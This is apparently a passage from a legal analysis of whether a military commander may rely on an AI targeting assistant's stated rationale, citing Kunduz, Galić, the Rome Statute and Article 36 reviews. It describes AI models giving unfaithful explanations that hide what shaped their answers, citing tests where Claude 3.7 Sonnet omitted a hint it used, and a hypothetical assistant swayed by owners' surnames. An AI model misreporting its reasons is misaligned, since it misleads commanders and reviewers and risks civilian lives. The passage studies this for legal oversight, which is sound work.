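Lawyers for a commander who had not tested the rationale would start by comparing it with ordinary staff work. Commanders have always relied on summaries written by people whose real reasons they cannot see, and some of those people rationalise too. The Yugoslavia committee did not blame NATO's leaders for believing the CIA. How suspicion first arose also matters little in law, since a commander may attack a real arms store that a spiteful neighbour reported. Demanding proof that a rationale is faithful would hold software to a standard that no human staff meets. It might also encourage forces to buy tools that give no reasons.

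The opposing argument is that a commander can reasonably trust staff officers because they have legal duties, can face questions and punishment, and have a history with the commander. An AI assistant has no such duties and cannot face punishment, and developers train it partly on what readers approve of.

The commander is also on notice that a model's explanation may be unfaithful. Using information reasonably includes considering how reliable its source is, and in three out of four cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint in Anthropic's tests, it did not mention the hint. An officer who knew that an informant hid his real reasons that often would not take his word for them. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful"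 about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force.

Both arguments have a weak point. The embassy precedent concerned a wrong location, and the committee did not consider leaders who had been warned that a source misreports its own reasons. The published disclosure rates come from civilian exam questions and older models, and an officer in a targeting cell may never have seen them. Notice is easier to show for the lawyers and officials who chose the assistant than for its users.

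Whether the rationale needs to be faithful depends on how the commander uses it. It doesn't if the commander only uses it to find the relevant reports, then reads them and judges compound C from them. But a commander who counts the assistant's preference as further evidence, or as a reason to strike C before E, is relying on the rationale to explain accurately why the assistant chose C. For a planned strike on a building, the case against doing that without a test is stronger than the case for it, because the test is easy to run and the research is public. When troops are under fire, there may be no time for the test, but the commander can still give the rationale no weight.

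An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer described doing with Lavender, cannot read the reports or test the rationale. The comparison with ordinary staff work does little to help this officer, because it assumes that the commander weighed the advice. The finding that West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice would not help either, because a court would ask what this officer did.

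### Honest mistakes

An unreasonable approval is not necessarily a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker intends it, and a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the mental state the crime requires. On that wording, a commander who honestly believed that compound C held weapons would probably have a defence even if the belief was careless. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the statute.

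The Galić judgment is stricter because it treats recklessness as enough. A commander who had seen name-swap results for this assistant and approved a weak case on its recommendation would be closer to recklessness than one who had never heard of the problem.

A force can also find a breach of the law without finding a crime. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building that insurgents held. US investigators concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures. An investigation into a careless approval of compound C, if there were one, would probably end in a similar way.

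The state's legal responsibility is separate from the commander's. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rules when its commander makes a reasonable mistake about a target. A state would have more trouble arguing that the mistake was reasonable if its testers could have found the fault in the assistant but nobody had asked them to look.

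No court appears to have ruled on whether a commander may rely on a language model's rationale, or whether an unfaithful rationale affects the legality of an attack. The answers for compound C therefore rest on analogies with a retreating general, a misplaced embassy and an informant near two fuel tankers. An early ruling is unlikely because the Protocol's list of grave breaches, which states must prosecute, does not include failure to verify. A criminal court would normally consider that failure only as evidence of another offence.

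### Legal review of the assistant

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This gives lawyers a chance to examine a tool before anyone uses it. The United States is not bound by the article but has its own policy of reviewing weapons before it acquires them.

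It is unclear whether an assistant that nominates targets falls under either rule. It is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and if every advisory program counted as a method of warfare, lawyers would have to review mapping software and spreadsheets. But a program that proposes a particular house for attack contributes more directly to the attack than a map does. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software kill chain, the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition in US policy.

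Congress has already added provisions on legal reviews to its oversight of weapons under Directive 3000.09, according to AGORA's summary of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The summary refers to lethal autonomous weapon systems, which do not include an assistant that only nominates targets.

International law does not prohibit every use of an assistant that sometimes responds to surnames, so the lawyers reviewing it could approve its use with conditions. They might require the force to remove owners' names from the files, test the assistant by swapping names in invented nominations, and tell commanders that a rationale is not evidence about the target. A commander who ignored that last warning would find it much harder to claim to have acted reasonably.

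The conditions would also have to cover updates, because an updated model may respond to names differently from the one the lawyers examined. If the supplier changes the model in April, a review completed in March is weak evidence about the nomination of compound C in May.
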